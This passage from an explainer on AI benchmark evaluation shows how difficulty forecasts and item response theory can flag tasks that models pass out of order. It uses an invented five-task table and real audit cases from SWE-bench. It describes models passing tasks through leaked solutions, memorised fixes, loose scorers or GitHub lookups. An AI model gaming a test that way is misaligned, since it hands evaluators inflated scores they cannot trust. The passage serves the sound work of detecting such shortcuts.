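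It is less clear whether the researchers got the order of the milestones right. The 9 they expected may not all be among the 10 that happened. If, say, a third of all the milestones had been reached, a forecaster who knew only that share could have scored 0.22 without ranking them, by giving each a 33% chance. Each researcher also answered only a random subset of the questions, so the medians for different milestones come from different groups of people.

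The milestones also differ from benchmark tasks in that no program scored them, so Levermore judged from public results alone whether each had been reached. The survey is evidence that experts can forecast the general pace of progress some years ahead, but it provides little evidence on whether a formula can predict which of two programming tasks the next model will solve first.

### A hard task that falls first

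In an invented example, evaluators predict the difficulty of five private tasks without looking at any model's results on them. They then give four generations of a model ten attempts at each task, with the same software and token limit every time. The table shows how many attempts passed.

| Task | Predicted difficulty | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
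| A | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a task counts as solved when a model passes at least half its attempts. Task A is first solved by the second generation of models, B by the third and C by the fourth, as predicted. D hasn't been solved yet. E was predicted to be solved last, but the first generation solved it.

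Luck can't explain the first generation's nine passes in ten attempts at E. Its results on the other four tasks fit an ability of about −1.4. If E's difficulty were 4, each attempt would have a 1/(1 + e^5.4) chance of passing, or about 0.5%. Even one pass in ten attempts would be unusual, though possible. Something must therefore be wrong with the task, the prediction or the assumption that all five tasks measure the same ability.

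The table shows which task to investigate but not what happened. Evaluators have at least five explanations to check:

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | Read the passing transcripts, then remove the source and run the task again | The model copies the solution, and fails without it |
| Loose scorer | Submit empty and deliberately wrong answers, and have an expert inspect the passing work | The scorer accepts work that doesn't do the task |
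| Targeted training | Write new tasks of the same type, and equally hard tasks of other types | The model passes the same type but not the others |
| Wrong difficulty estimate | Have skilled people attempt the task | They find it easy |
| Real jump in ability | Write new tasks of several types with the same predicted difficulty | The model passes most of them without a shortcut |

Testing the scorer and reading a few transcripts take the least time, so it makes sense to start there. A transcript may not show that the model memorised an answer in training, because the model can write the answer down without any working. A better check for memorisation is to change the task's details so that the memorised answer is wrong.

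The table makes a broad jump in ability a less likely explanation, because such a jump should have helped with D as well, and even the fourth generation usually fails D. If E had gone unsolved until a walkthrough appeared online, and every model with internet access had passed it afterwards, the timing would suggest a leak.

More than one explanation can be true. For example, a company might train its models on many similar puzzles, and E might also have a loose scorer. If targeted training is the whole explanation, the ability may still be real. In that case, evaluators would have to correct their forecast, not the model's score.

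### When every model takes the same shortcut

Suppose the evaluators had no independent prediction and estimated difficulty from the results themselves. If they keep the abilities that fit tasks A to D, E's passes correspond to a difficulty of about −3.1. That makes E the easiest task by a wide margin, and it then seems unsurprising that models passed it first. The expected numbers of passes become 8.5, 9.7, 9.9 and 10, almost exactly what the models achieved, so the evaluators would see nothing to investigate.

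Item response theory can't distinguish an easy task from a hard task with an easy shortcut, because both produce the same passes and failures. Krsteski and Meyer acknowledge this, noting that their fitted difficulties may include the effects of familiarity, strict scoring and impossible tasks.

Careful statistical checks on models' results may not distinguish easy questions from memorised ones. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks in 25 benchmarks from models' results. For most benchmarks, they chose 12 models that ranged from weak to strong and gave them up to 32 attempts at each question. Every benchmark passed all seven of their checks on the data and the fit, which is good evidence that the estimates are stable. But a question whose answer every model has memorised also gives very stable results, so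 it would probably pass such checks as an easy question. Sun and colleagues describe difficulty as relative to the models' ability.

A shortcut is easier to see if only some models use it. If the first generation had passed E nine times and the other three had failed every attempt, those failures would have kept the estimated difficulty high, and the nine passes would have stood out. A version of item response theory that includes discrimination can also help when a leak works equally well for weak and strong models, because ability then has little effect on the result. It won't help if more capable models are better at finding the leak, because success then rises with ability, as it does on an ordinary task.

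Evaluators therefore need an estimate of difficulty that doesn't depend on models' results on the task in question. The formulas in the three studies only partly meet this condition, because they are fitted to models' results on other tasks. If answers to a certain type of task are often available online, a formula will predict that a new task of that type is easy, and a pass won't look surprising.

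Krsteski and Meyer measure each task's difficulty relative to the average for its benchmark, which can hide a shortcut that affects the whole benchmark. If a leak makes every task three units easier, the average also falls by three units, and no task stands out.

Memorisation can make entropy an unreliable predictor of difficulty. Models are less uncertain about text they have seen before, and other researchers have used this to detect training contamination. If the small models used to measure entropy have memorised a task, and so has the model being tested, the task's predicted and observed difficulty may both fall.

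Human completion time avoids these problems, as long as the people can't look up the answer either, but it is only a rough substitute. When Krsteski and Meyer used difficulty for models to predict human times on 1,676 tasks, their predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with the actual times. Evaluators would therefore do better to combine human times with a formula's prediction than to rely on either alone.

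### Tests of the diagnostic so far

The studies found that formulas can predict the difficulty of held-back tasks to some extent. The separate claim that out-of-order successes are more likely than other passes to involve shortcuts is based mostly on reasoning rather than tests.

Krsteski and Meyer made a start by subtracting predicted difficulty from observed difficulty. A positive difference means that agents found the task harder than predicted, perhaps because it is faulty. A negative one means they found it easier, perhaps because they had seen the answer. The researchers tried this on two Django tasks that OpenAI had discussed in its February audit of SWE-bench Verified:

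| Problem reported by OpenAI | Agents' success rate | Observed difficulty | Predicted difficulty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions leave out a requirement | 9% | 1.46 | 0.05 | +1.41 |
| Models had memorised the fix | 72% | −0.51 | 0.05 | −0.56 |

Both differences have the expected sign, but the formula predicted the same difficulty for the two tasks, so only their success rates distinguish them, and those are available without a prediction. The difference for the memorised task is small. If the formula's errors follow a bell curve and are as large as a correlation of 0.4 implies, more than a quarter of sound tasks would have a difference at least that far below zero.

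The task with the missing requirement appears to be the one that needs the unstated parameter `edit_only`, which GPT-5.2 seems to have known from later versions of Django. Most agents failed it, so the difference between the prediction and the average result points to a faulty task, even though one model may have had an unfair advantage. Evaluators looking for shortcuts should therefore compare the prediction with each model's results as well as with the average.

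At its current accuracy, predicting difficulty may add little to the simpler check of flagging the tasks with the lowest observed difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and shortcuts make 25 of them look two standard deviations easier than they should. Reviewers are willing to examine a tenth of the sound tasks, about 48, by mistake. Using observed difficulty alone, they will find about 19 of the 25 shortcuts. If they also use a formula whose predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with difficulty, they will find about 20. With a correlation of 0.8, they would find 24 or 25. The formula helps more if the shortcuts are on tasks that it correctly rates as hard, since those don't look suspiciously easy in the results.

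Evaluators could test the diagnostic on a benchmark where people have already confirmed the shortcuts. SWE-bench Pro is a good candidate, because blocking GitHub showed which tasks one model could no longer pass. A team that didn't know which tasks those were could predict every task's difficulty, compare the predictions with the model's results from before GitHub was blocked, and publish a list of the tasks that didn't fit the predicted order. The predictions would be worth the effort if this list contained clearly more of the confirmed shortcuts than an equally long list of the tasks that models pass most often.
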